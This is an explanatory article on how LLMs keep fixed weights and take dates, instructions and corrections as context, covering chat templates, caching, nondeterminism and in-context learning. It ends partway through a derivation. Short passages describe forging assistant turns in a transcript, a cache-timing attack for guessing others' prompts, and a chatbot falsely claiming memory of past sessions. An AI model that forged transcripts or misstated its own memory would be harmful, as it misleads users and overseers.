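# Whether large language models learn while in use, and how dates, instructions and other context reach them

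## What is fixed and what varies when a model is in use

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. A developer trains a model on a very large amount of text and then releases it, and people may use it for months or years. Normally, nothing they type changes the numbers that make up the model. The model can still take a correction, follow a company's rules or state today's date, because this information reaches it as text while it is in use.

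Suppose a user asks a chatbot when a small-town museum opened, and it answers 1962. The user says the right year is 1926, and the model uses that year for the rest of the chat, in a summary, a draft leaflet and a calculation of the museum's age. A week later the user asks the same question in a new chat and gets 1962. The model is exactly the same in both chats, even though it seemed to learn the right year in the first and seems to have learned nothing when asked again.

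### Tokens, weights and training

A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A token averages about three quarters of a word, according to the software developer Simon Willison in *Training is not the same as chatting* (2024). Each token has its own number, so the model receives text as a list of numbers.

What the model does with that list depends on its weights, or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected nodes, in which a weight is the strength of one connection. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights. What a model has learned about museums, dates and grammar is spread across all its weights, so no single weight holds the museum's opening year.

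Training sets the weights. Software shows the model a piece of text, has it predict the next token, and compares the prediction with the token that really follows. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training the model's guesses are close to random. Engineers call the measure of error the loss, and for a single prediction it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the model gave "right" a probability of 2%, the loss is −ln(0.02), or about 3.9. At 50% it is about 0.7. The software then works out, for each weight, which direction of change would reduce the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way:

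new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient of the loss)

For each weight, the gradient gives the direction of change that would raise the loss and how steeply the loss would rise. Subtracting the gradient therefore moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. A training run repeats this step many times. Developers then adjust the weights further by training the model on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its replies, to turn a text predictor into a usable assistant.

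Inference means running a trained model to produce output. The software applies the weights to the input tokens, layer by layer, and computes a probability for every token the model could write next. Ordinary inference computes no loss, so there is nothing to adjust the weights by. A person would read the message "the right year is 1926" as a correction, but the software processes it as more input tokens, and no part of the system computes a loss from it.

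### Which part changes during a chat

One line of notation covers the whole process:

p(next token | context; weights)

A large language model uses its weights and the context to calculate the probability of each possible next token. The context is all the tokens the model can take into account when it produces the next one. The developer changes the weights during training, but when the model is in use, they stay fixed and only the context changes.

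In the museum example, the context holds little more than the question when the user first asks, and the model might give 1926 a probability of 3%. (The figures are invented, and a year is treated as one token for simplicity.) After the correction, the context also holds the wrong answer, the user's objection and a request for a leaflet. The weights are the same, but when the model reaches the year in the leaflet, it might now give 1926 a probability of 97%. In the new chat a week later, the context again holds little more than the question, so the probability is 3% again.

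The model writes a reply by repeating this calculation. Software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the model again for the next token. Because the pick usually involves some chance, the same question can get different answers, as OpenAI notes. The new chat might therefore produce 1926 by luck, so a single right answer in a new chat is weak evidence that a model has learned anything.

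Programmers call a function of this sort stateless because its output depends only on its input and it keeps no record of earlier calls. Willison recommends thinking of a language model this way. In a chat, the input is the conversation so far plus the latest message, and a new chat starts with none of the earlier conversation. The context window limits how much text the input can contain. If a chat outgrows it and the software drops the oldest messages, the correction can be lost with them, and the model may answer 1962 again even in the same chat.

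### Two senses of "learn"

In one sense, a model learns when training makes lasting changes to its weights. In another, it learns when material in its context changes or improves its behaviour, even though its weights stay the same. Researchers call this second kind in-context learning, and it covers much more than accepting a corrected date. For instance, if a user shows a model a few sentences labelled positive or negative, the model will then label new ones. In *Solving a machine-learning mystery*, an article for MIT's news office, Zewe (2023) remarked that this looks odd because the model seems to learn a new task "without learning anything at all".

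Some people object to saying that a model learns while in use. They argue that the weights and the rules for combining them are the same before and after, so the model has acquired nothing and has only computed a new result from a new input. Defenders of the term answer that the model's activations, the temporary numbers that each layer computes and passes on, do change as it reads. They add that a person who holds a phone number in mind for half a minute relies on a passing state of the brain, yet few would deny that the person has learned the number for that half minute.

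Much of this disagreement is about vocabulary, since both sides agree on the mechanism. For someone using a chatbot, the practical difference is where the change is stored and how to remove it. If the user deletes the correction and the later messages that repeat it, then runs the model again, it answers 1962 as before. Pasting the correction into a stranger's chat makes the model answer 1926 there too. A change in the weights, by contrast, affects everyone who uses those weights, and editing a transcript can't remove it.

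### The model and the product around it

Almost everyone uses a model through a product that contains a good deal of other software. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) use "assistant" for the deployed system, with its interface and configuration, and "model" for the LLM inside it. They point out that tools with similar interfaces can have very different abilities. ChatGPT, for example, gained the ability to run Python code in 2023, at first as an option for paying subscribers and later by default.

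If a user corrects the year a model gives for a museum, the model may give the right year a week later without having learned from the user. If the user reopens the old chat, the product sends the model the stored transcript, including the correction. In a new chat, a memory feature may add a short note it saved about the museum, or the product may search the web and add text from the museum's own page to the context. The model's weights stay the same in all of these cases.

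The product may also have switched to a different model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that GPT-5.6 Sol began rolling out in ChatGPT on July 9, 2026. Someone who asked about the museum in June and again in August may have used two sets of weights under one product name. The newer model could have learned the right year from its training data, independently of the user's complaint.

Companies that build on a model directly usually want to avoid such surprises, and providers let them name an exact version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page offers snapshots, which lock in one version of the model. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never updates the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and an updated version gets a new ID. Anthropic adds that behaviour can still change slightly because the systems around the weights change, including the router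 that directs requests, the safety classifiers and the logic that picks tokens. So even a real and repeatable shift in a model's behaviour does not show that its weights have changed.

Storing a chat is also different from training on it. OpenAI gives ChatGPT users separate settings for memory and for whether their chats may help improve its models. A user could forbid training but keep memory on, and the museum's year might then still be available in that user's later chats while the original chat stayed out of the training data.

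### Why it looks as though the model has learned

The belief that a chatbot learns from its users is reasonable. Willison observes that these tools imitate human conversational partners, who constantly update what they know, and that computers have better memories than people. The user in the museum example also has direct evidence, because the correction held in the leaflet and everywhere else until the chat ended. Nothing on the screen shows whether a fact came from the weights or from earlier in the chat.

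An assistant's statements about its own memory can mislead users. O'Brien and colleagues read real conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a free chatbot whose setup is public and which had no access to earlier sessions. When one user explained that a laptop had died in the middle of an earlier conversation about physics, the assistant asked whether the user would like to continue it. When another user asked to be reminded of an earlier message, the assistant correctly replied that it retained nothing between interactions. A model produces statements about its memory by predicting tokens, as it does all other text, so they can be wrong in the same way.

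Companies say that their products learn from users. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", unless they opt out. That is true, but it refers to later rounds of training. The museum correction may be included in the training material for a future version, and might or might not affect it, but that later training played no part in getting the leaflet right.

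People easily confuse these processes. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory feature. Some imagined their chats going into the model through something like continuous training, and one worried that this had been happening from the beginning. Others thought memory ended with the dialogue window, which is true of a model on its own but not of ChatGPT with its memory feature switched on. The idea that user input is training data also came up in earlier interviews, reported in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023).

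The confusion also wastes people's effort. Willison had heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT in the hope of training a better bot. When OpenAI later let ChatGPT draw on past conversations, he wrote that the product had moved closer to what users had assumed all along, though information from those conversations still reached the model as text.

### Why developers keep the weights fixed

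A neural network's weights do not have to be fixed while it is in use. They change with every batch of text during training, and the developer could in principle keep updating them after release. Developers stop because a fixed set of weights is much easier to run and to vouch for.

One set of weights can serve every user. Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic whom Willison quotes, described the Claude model of 2024 as a static file that tens of thousands of identical servers load and never alter. If users' corrections changed the weights, Anthropic would have to either apply the changes for everyone, in which case one user's error, lie or private detail could appear in answers to strangers, or store and load a separate set of changes for each customer.

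Fixed weights also let a developer test a model before release and know that the results apply to what people will use. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on updating models after release, notes that a benchmark report or a certification refers to one exact file, bit for bit, and that the usual ways of writing new knowledge into the weights produce a different file. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem write that an update requires training equipment and a new round of evaluation and safety checks, and that it risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities while acquiring new ones. All three work for a company that makes an external memory system for AI agents, so they have a commercial reason to stress the drawbacks of retraining. The risk of forgetting is real, though, and *In-Cell Learning* starts from the same concern.

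If a new version turns out badly, the provider can reload the old file. If a model shifted a little with every conversation, the provider could restore an earlier state only if someone had saved it. Researchers are working on ways to let a model learn during use and still be restored. *In-Cell Learning* keeps what the model has newly learned in a separate file, which the operator (the company deploying the model) can later subtract. Developers also retrain their models between versions, and some experimental systems update weights during use. For most deployed models, however, the trade-off remains. As Tablan and colleagues describe, an agent that works out a difficult customer request today starts from zero when the same request arrives tomorrow, unless the software around it has kept a record.

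## How a request is assembled and read by the model

A model that retains nothing between requests depends on other software, which engineers call a harness, to send it whatever it needs. The harness builds the model's input, runs any tools the model calls and returns the results. ChatGPT has one, and so does Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

### From separate messages to one sequence

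The harness holds most of the request before the user presses Enter. It has the system prompt, which the provider or operator places ahead of the conversation and usually hides from the user. It also has descriptions of the tools the model may call, and the conversation so far. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, Claude Code adds "project context", including a file of standing notes called CLAUDE.md. The user's new message goes at the end.

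The exact order depends on the company. In its guide to prompt caching, OpenAI lists a hidden message of its own first, then the tool definitions, the developer's instructions and the conversation. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the tools first, then the system prompt and the messages. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI puts instructions that apply only to the current request after the conversation instead of before it.

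At this stage the messages are still separate, each labelled with its author. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a language model continues a single sequence of tokens, whether or not it was trained for chat. A chat template therefore joins the messages into one sequence and adds markers to show where each message begins and who wrote it.

OpenAI has published Harmony, the template for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's page for the Harmony software shows a short conversation after the template has joined it into one sequence. The sequence opens with a marker for the start of a message, the word "system" and a marker for the start of the content. Plain text follows, beginning with a line that identifies the model as ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI. The next two lines are "Knowledge cutoff: 2024-06" and "Current date: 2025-06-28". A few more lines set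 the reasoning effort to high and list formatting rules, and then a marker closes the message.

The next message is labeled "developer" and contains the operator's instruction, "Always respond in riddles", along with descriptions of two tools, one that gets the user's location and one that gets the weather in a named city. The user's message, "What is the weather like in SF?", comes next. The sequence ends with another start marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there.

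Software wrote the cutoff and date lines into the prompt as text, just as it wrote the instruction about riddles. The model has no clock to check the date against, so if the software had written 2031, the model would have read 2031.

Providers sometimes add such lines without being asked. In a forum thread titled *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a poster writing on OpenAI's behalf confirmed that the company appended a sentence about the knowledge cutoff to developers' system messages for GPT-4o mini, an older small model. The poster said that without the sentence, the model was more likely to make mistakes about the previous year's events. Developers may therefore be unable to tell from their own code exactly what a model has read.

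A model works well only with the template it saw in training. Two small open models, Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, mark the user's messages differently, and Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers would make either one drastically worse. OpenAI tells developers not to use gpt-oss without Harmony. Official templates can also contain errors. In *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user reported that the template distributed with the larger gpt-oss model differed from OpenAI's published description, mostly in its handling of tools. Two services can therefore run the same weights on the same conversation but give the model different sequences.

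### From text to the first token of the reply

A program called a tokenizer now turns the sequence into numbers. The gpt-oss tokenizer has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It uses byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens by merging pairs of characters that often occur together, so a common word is usually one token and a rare word several. OpenAI added special tokens for Harmony's markers but none for dates, and the tokenizer splits "2025-06-28" into groups of digits and hyphens, as it would a part number.

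The model looks up each token and gets a list of 2,880 numbers that represents it. In the larger gpt-oss model, these lists pass through 36 layers, each with two main parts. The first part, attention, lets each token's list take in information from earlier tokens. The second part processes each list separately. It contains 128 small networks called experts, and a router picks four of them for each token, so only about 5.1 billion of the model's 116.8 billion weights are used for any one token. The choice of experts depends on the text, but processing the text doesn't change the weights.

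For attention, the layer computes three shorter lists from each token's list: a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what kind of information would be useful at that position. The key encodes what kind of information a token has, and the value encodes the information itself. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on:

score of token j = (query · key of j) / √d

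share of token j = e^(score of j) / sum of e^(score) over all those tokens

result = sum of (share × value) over all those tokens

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and d is the length of each list, which is 64 in gpt-oss. Suppose the model has started to call the weather tool and is about to write the name of the city, and only three earlier tokens matter: "SF", "weather" and "riddles", with invented scores of 4, 1 and 0. Their shares are then 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so nearly all the information comes from "SF". Each gpt-oss layer runs 64 such comparisons side by side, and the information they pick up is rarely as easy to interpret as this. Half of the layers can use only the most recent 128 tokens, while the rest can use the entire context.

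When the model processes a token, it can draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones. The operator's instruction about riddles comes before the question about the weather, so it can affect how the model processes the question, but the question cannot affect how the model processes the instruction.

At the last position, just after the word "assistant", the model computes a score for each of the 201,088 tokens and converts the scores into probabilities. Software then picks one token. With gpt-oss, this first token is normally a marker that the user never sees. Every message in Harmony must include a channel, which separates the model's reasoning from its tool calls and final answers, so the model generates the channel first and then the rest of the reply, one token at a time.

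A reply therefore continues a document that somebody else started. Some providers have let developers write the start of the reply too. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* gives an example in which a developer asks an older Claude model a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant" and starts the reply with "The answer is (". The model adds a single letter, C. Anthropic's newer models return an error if a developer tries this.

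### Why every turn resends the conversation

If the user now asks "And tomorrow?", the model can't interpret the question from those two words alone. It has kept no record of San Francisco or the weather, so the harness sends the whole conversation again with the new message at the end. OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless" in its guide to conversation state, and Anthropic's developer interface works the same way by default.

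Requests therefore get longer as a chat goes on. Take a system prompt of 1,000 tokens, user messages of 100 tokens and replies of 200 tokens. Request number n contains the system prompt, n user messages and n − 1 replies:

1,000 + 100n + 200(n − 1) tokens

| Request | Tokens sent | Also in the previous request | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 0 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 1,400 | 1,100 | 300 |
| 5 | 2,300 | 2,000 | 300 |
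| 10 | 3,800 | 3,500 | 300 |

The tenth request holds 3,800 tokens, of which the user has just typed 100. Over all ten requests, the model takes in 24,500 tokens of input, though the user typed only 1,000.

A developer posted real figures of this kind on OpenAI's forum, in a thread called *Tokens usage on Response API with previous message*. The first request had 148 input tokens and produced 775 output tokens. The second had 1,071 input tokens, the third 2,068, and the ninth 8,373. Each input after the first equals the previous input plus the previous output, plus 148 tokens for the new turn.

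The transcript is the model's only record of the conversation, so anyone who controls it can change what the model treats as having happened. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude" and that developers can write them. If a developer inserted an assistant message promising a refund, it would appear in the transcript where the model's own replies appear.

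Some harnesses also leave things out deliberately. OpenAI instructs developers to remove gpt-oss's reasoning from earlier turns, so at the third question the model can see its first two answers but not how it reached them. Some newer OpenAI models can see their earlier reasoning if the developer sends it back with the rest of the conversation. When a Claude Code session grows too long, the harness replaces the message history with a summary, a step known as compaction. Any detail missing from the summary is then no longer in the model's context.

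Several companies now offer to store the conversation, so that a developer can send only the new message and a reference to the old ones. The provider's server then puts the same full input together again for each request, so the model is rereading the conversation, not remembering it. According to OpenAI's *Get input token counts*, the server places the stored items ahead of the new input, and OpenAI charges for all the earlier tokens in the chain every time. Microsoft's version works the same way, according to Govaerdhanan (2026), a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's support forum who was answering a customer. The customer had hoped to store a 19,000-token system prompt once and stop paying for it, but those tokens still count as input on every request.

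Stored conversations also expire, under rules unrelated to the model. OpenAI keeps individual responses for 30 days by default, or longer if they belong to a saved conversation. Anthropic is testing a similar feature, message threads, each of which expires five minutes after its last request.

### Tool results, images and sound

In the Harmony example, the model can get the weather only by writing a tool call in a format that the harness recognises. When gpt-oss writes a call to the weather tool with "San Francisco, CA" as the location, the harness stops the model and runs the tool. It then adds the result to the sequence as another message and runs the model on the longer sequence. If the result is "14 °C, fog", the model can write a riddle about fog. The user sees one question and one answer, but the model has run on two separate requests. An agent that edits files or searches the web may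 need hundreds.

Search results and the contents of files reach the model in the same way. The harness controls when a file is read, and the model works from the version that the harness sent. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md when a session starts and again after a compaction. If a programmer edits the file during a session, the model normally keeps using the old version.

Images take up places in the same sequence as text. In many models, a separate part of the network divides a picture into small patches and turns them into lists of numbers, which the layers then process together with the lists for the words. In an example from Anthropic, a request to Claude containing a picture of a sunset and the question "What is in the above image?" comes to 1,030 input tokens, compared with 30 for an example with three short text messages. An image has to be sent again with every request to remain available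 to the model. Claude Code drops the oldest images when a request would exceed the limit on their number or total size, and the user then has to share an image again if it is still needed.

Sound can reach a model in two ways. Some products convert speech to text first and send only the transcript, so the model gets no information about the speaker's tone or pauses unless the transcript mentions them. Other models process audio directly, turning short stretches of sound into lists of numbers in much the same way as patches of an image.

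### The key-value cache and prompt caching

Reprocessing all the earlier text for each new token would waste a lot of computation. Suppose the model has read the 3,800 tokens of the tenth request and is writing its 200-token reply. Without a shortcut, it would process 3,800 tokens to produce the first token of the reply, 3,801 to produce the second, and so on up to 3,999 for the last, or 779,900 in all.

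Nearly all of this work repeats earlier work. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same when more text follows. The server can therefore save them in a key-value cache. The model processes the 3,800 tokens once, and each layer stores a key and a value for every token. For each new token, the model computes one new query, key and value, compares the query with the stored keys, and adds the new key and value to the cache. The model then processes only 3,999 tokens for the whole reply.

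Storing keys and values takes memory. Each layer of gpt-oss stores eight keys and eight values per token, each made of 64 numbers. That is 1,024 numbers per token in each layer, and 36,864 across all 36 layers of the larger model. For 3,800 tokens the total is about 140 million numbers, although the layers that attend to only the last 128 tokens can discard older entries.

Prompt caching applies the same idea across requests. The tenth request begins with the same 3,500 tokens that made up the ninth. If the server has kept the keys and values from the ninth request, it can load them and process only the 300 new tokens. On most of OpenAI's recent models, reading a token from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price, and writing one costs 1.25 times the normal price. The input for the tenth request then costs as much as 725 tokens at the normal price (3,500 × 0.1 + 300 × 1.25) instead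 of 3,800.

The match has to be exact from the first token. If a harness changes one character near the beginning, every later token follows different text, so the server has to recompute their keys and values. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put timestamps and other changing details at the end of their instructions or in later messages. Claude Code's designers likewise put the text that changes least at the start.

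OpenAI keeps a prompt cache for at least 30 minutes by default on its recent models, or 12 hours at a higher price. Anthropic's default is five minutes, counted from the start of a request. If the model takes four minutes to write a reply, the user has about one minute left to send the next message at the cheaper rate.

The cache holds the results of reading the conversation, so it could be called a kind of memory. It differs from learning because it contains nothing that the model couldn't compute again from the same text and weights. If the server deletes the cache, the next reply takes longer and costs more, but the model has the same information. The cache is also useless without the text, because the harness or the provider's server must still supply the full conversation to find a match. Each model needs its own cache, so if a user switches models in the middle of a Claude Code session,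 the conversation remains but the new model has to read the whole transcript from the start.

However, someone could send guesses at another person's prompt and watch for cache hits to work out whether that text had recently passed through the system. OpenAI lets developers keep their customers' caches separate, partly to prevent this. Such an attack gets information from the provider's equipment without the model learning anything.

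### Why identical input can produce different replies

The most familiar cause of variation is sampling, the partly random choice of each token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is:

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / sum of e^(z/T) over all tokens

Here zᵢ is the model's score for token i and T is the temperature. Suppose a model is choosing between two years for the museum's opening and gives 1926 a probability of 97% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises this to 99.9%, and raising it to 2 lowers it to 85%. At a temperature of 0, the software takes the token with the highest score.

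A model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to where they give Feynman's birth date as May 11, 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other eight with "New York City". Both are correct, but once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text.

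The cause was rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. But 4 + 4 makes 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. The results for a user's request can therefore vary slightly depending on how busy the server is. Usually the difference is far too small to matter, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, it can decide which one scores higher.

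Many engineers had blamed varying replies on graphics chips, which run many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab argued that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models. After the lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical, which supports its argument. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Across 50 trials in normal mode, some tests produced a single output and one produced 18 different ones. In deterministic mode, every test produced a single output.

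Producing consistent replies takes longer. In a separate test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies, and the lab's improved deterministic version took 42. A company with many users might accept occasional changes in wording in exchange for the faster speed.

None of this variation gives the model information about the world. The random numbers used in sampling are unrelated to the user's question. The rounding differences depend on how busy the server is, which varies with the time of day, so in principle they carry a trace of the time. But that trace consists of tiny changes in the last digits of billions of numbers, and the model has no undisturbed version to compare them with. It also has no access to its replies to other copies of the same request.

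## What a model learns from its context

In the museum example, the model just had to reuse a year that the user had typed. Models can also pick up rules that nobody has stated. Suppose the context contains six labelled pairs of numbers and a seventh pair without a label:

| Pair | Label |
|---|---|
| 12, 80 | Baz |
| 33, 41 | Baz |
| 75, 20 | Rud |
| 61, 88 | Baz |
| 40, 15 | Rud |
| 90, 64 | Rud |
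| 58, 97 | ? |

Every pair labelled Baz has its smaller number first, so the missing label should be Baz. The model can't have memorised this, because the labels are nonsense words that someone could have assigned by tossing a coin. Swapping Baz and Rud in all six examples makes Rud the right answer, and a model that has picked up the rule will change its answer while its weights stay the same.

In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) used these labels because they rarely occur in training text. They gave Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, up to 200 examples of each label and then tested it on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The model could learn to compare two numbers from the examples in its prompt, and it could also learn versions of the task with less obvious rules.

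This is in-context learning from examples. Researchers call each worked example a shot, so the table above is a six-shot prompt. Learning from a handful of examples is called few-shot learning.

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 made the idea famous. *When Context Sticks* (2026) recounts that GPT-3, given only examples in its prompt, could sometimes perform nearly as well as models that had been fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular task. The GPT-3 paper described two loops. In the outer loop, training adjusts the weights over a wide range of tasks. In the inner loop, which runs during inference, the model adapts its internal calculations to the examples without changing the weights.

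The original definition of in-context learning covered any new task that a model could infer from its context, whether from examples or from a description in ordinary language. *Nested Learning* (2025) notes that later work narrowed it to transformers trained to predict the next token. Most experiments use lists of examples because these are easier to control than descriptions.

### How much models pick up

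De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested four models on nine tasks built mostly from artificial symbols, with up to 100 examples in the prompt. Each model made 1.89 million predictions. Five of the tasks show how uneven the results were:

| Task | Best average accuracy | Examples in the prompt | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 50 | 87% |
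| Does a string of 0s and 1s have an even number of 0s? | 80% | 100 | 95% |
| Is the second part of a string the first part backwards? | 61% | 100 | 72% |
| Do these moves lead through the maze to the exit? | 63% | 50 | not tested |
| What balance is left in the vending machine? | 16% | 5 | not tested |

Guessing would score 50% on the yes-or-no tasks. The best possible score was 95%, because de Wynter had deliberately mislabeled 5% of the items. The conventional methods were small programs, such as decision trees, trained on the same kind of data.

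Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful that "few-shot" suggests. When de Wynter replaced the written instructions with random words and kept the examples, accuracy started low but came close to the accuracy with proper instructions once there were enough examples, so the models relied mostly on the examples. They did worse when the test items differed statistically from the examples, especially if the prompt had them reason step by step. De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5, which are all old by now, and left out models trained to reason before answering.

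*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can absorb a body of new knowledge. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing material that models were unlikely to have seen in training, such as the legal system of an invented country or the manual for a fictional drone system. The 1,899 accompanying tasks could be solved without other software or web searches. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. On tasks that required finding a law in experimental data or working inside a simulated environment, the average was 11.8%.

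Without the context, the success rate was below 1%, so nearly all the models' successes depended on the new material, though they still failed most of the tasks. Many failures came from ignoring something in the context. GPT-5.1 graded the answers, including its own, but a follow-up paper, *From Context to Skills* (2026), reports that GPT-5.1's grades agreed with those of people and other models more than 90% of the time. The scores are for models from early 2026 and earlier, and newer models such as GPT-6.2 may do much better.

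### Copying with induction heads

Researchers have proposed several explanations of how a model with fixed weights can learn from its context. The simplest involves attention heads, the separate comparisons that each layer runs in parallel. Some heads, called induction heads, find an earlier place in the context that resembles the current one and copy what came next.

Suppose a document mentions "Professor Zelquist", an invented name, and the word "Professor" appears again later. (This example treats each word as one token.) In an early layer, one head adds information about the preceding token to each token's list of numbers, so the list for "Zelquist" now records that "Professor" came before it. In a later layer, another head's query from the second "Professor" matches tokens that followed an earlier "Professor". The match here is "Zelquist", so the head copies that token's value, which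 makes "Zelquist" more likely to be the next token. The weights contain a general copying procedure, so this works even for a name that never appeared in training.

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) traces this explanation to Olsson and colleagues (2022), who linked in-context learning to the appearance of induction heads during training. Olsson's team had causal evidence for small attention-only models but mostly correlational evidence for large models, where other mechanisms could also be involved.

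Copying can also cause mistakes. When Confavreux and colleagues arranged their examples so that the two labels strictly alternated, Llama-3-8B gave the first label to every pair of numbers it was then asked to label, even pairs that appeared in the prompt with the other label. The model was ignoring the numbers and continuing the alternation, in which the first label came next. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect. Confavreux's team didn't trace the mistake to particular heads, but continuing a pattern would produce this kind of mistake.

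An induction head alone can't label the pair 58, 97, because that pair doesn't appear earlier in the context. The model needs something more like a rule to label it.

### Working out which task the examples show

During training a model meets a huge number of tasks, including comparing numbers, sorting things into categories and translating. On one account, examples in a prompt help it work out which of these tasks it faces. In probability notation:

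p(label | examples, query) = sum over rules of p(rule | examples) × p(label | rule, query)

Suppose a model considers three possible rules for labeling number pairs. Under the first, Baz means that the smaller number comes first. Under the second, Rud means that the smaller number comes first. Under the third, the labels are random. If the model gives these rules probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80% before any examples, it gives Baz a probability of 50% for any new pair.

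The first rule predicts each of the six labels with certainty. The second gets the first label wrong, which rules it out. The third gives each label a probability of one half. After three examples, the first and third rules are equally likely, since 0.1 × 1 equals 0.8 × 1/8, and the probability of Baz for the seventh pair is 75%. After all six examples, the first rule has a probability of 89%, and the probability of Baz is 94%. The model's predictions can follow this pattern even if it doesn't carry out these steps explicitly.

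*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) reaches a similar view mathematically. It analyses a model that stops changing after training and then receives examples in its input, and concludes that such a model mostly identifies the task.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether models learn from the examples in a prompt. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) reviews a 2022 study by Min and colleagues in which replacing the examples' labels with random ones reduced accuracy only slightly. The examples must have helped in some way other than by supplying correct labels, perhaps by showing the model what kind of question to expect. Wei and colleagues later found that the result depended on model size, and that larger models did begin to learn from switched labels. Studies of small models have found that the variety of tasks in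 training affects whether in-context learning extends to new tasks.

The number task shows how training can influence the rule a model uses. The possible pairs form a square grid, and each rule divides it with a straight line, with Baz on one side and Rud on the other. "Smaller number first" gives a line at 45 degrees. When the true line was at 30 degrees, Llama-3-8B's answers implied a steeper one, and when it was at 60 degrees, they implied a shallower one. Both errors were towards the 45-degree line, a simple comparison of two numbers that surely appears many times in a model's training data.

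### Attention that imitates gradient descent

A third account compares attention with training. In a simple case, the context contains two examples of the rule y = wx: x = 1 with y = 2, and x = 2 with y = 4. Ordinary training could find w by starting at w = 0 and using half the squared error as the loss. The gradient over both examples is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10. With a step size of 0.2, one step gives w = 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2. For a new x of 3, the prediction is 6.

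Attention can get the same 6 without storing w. Each x is a key, each y is a value, and the new x is the query. Multiplying the query by the two keys gives 3 and 6. Multiplying those by their values and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and scaling by 0.2 gives 6. The two calculations use the same multiplications in a different order.

This is linear attention, a simplified form that uses the products directly instead of converting them into shares that add up to 1. Dherin and colleagues show that a single layer of linear attention, with suitable weights, computes exactly one step of gradient descent. They also describe work from 2023 in which von Oswald and colleagues trained simplified transformers on similar problems, and the trained models behaved in much the same way.

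The case is weaker for large language models. In 2023, one team experimented on large GPT models and interpreted in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, but their mathematics still relied on linear attention. Confavreux and colleagues cite later warnings that mechanisms found in small models may not carry over to larger ones trained on natural text. Their own results suggest that a model may switch between strategies, since Llama-3-8B sometimes continued a pattern, sometimes compared the numbers and sometimes fitted a line.

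Niu et al. (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, found that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but doesn't amount to running an independent symbolic algorithm. This fits a mixture of mechanisms better than any single one.

### A change in the weights that never happens

Dherin and colleagues also described the effect of context as a change in weights, without assuming linear attention. In each layer, attention passes its result to a second part, which starts by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, W. Let a be the attention result for a query token without the context, and a + d the result with it, so that d is the difference the context makes. With the context present, the layer computes W(a + d).

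They asked what change to W would produce the same result without the context. If M is that change, then:

(W + M)a = W(a + d)

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves Ma = Wd. As long as a isn't zero, one solution is:

M = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

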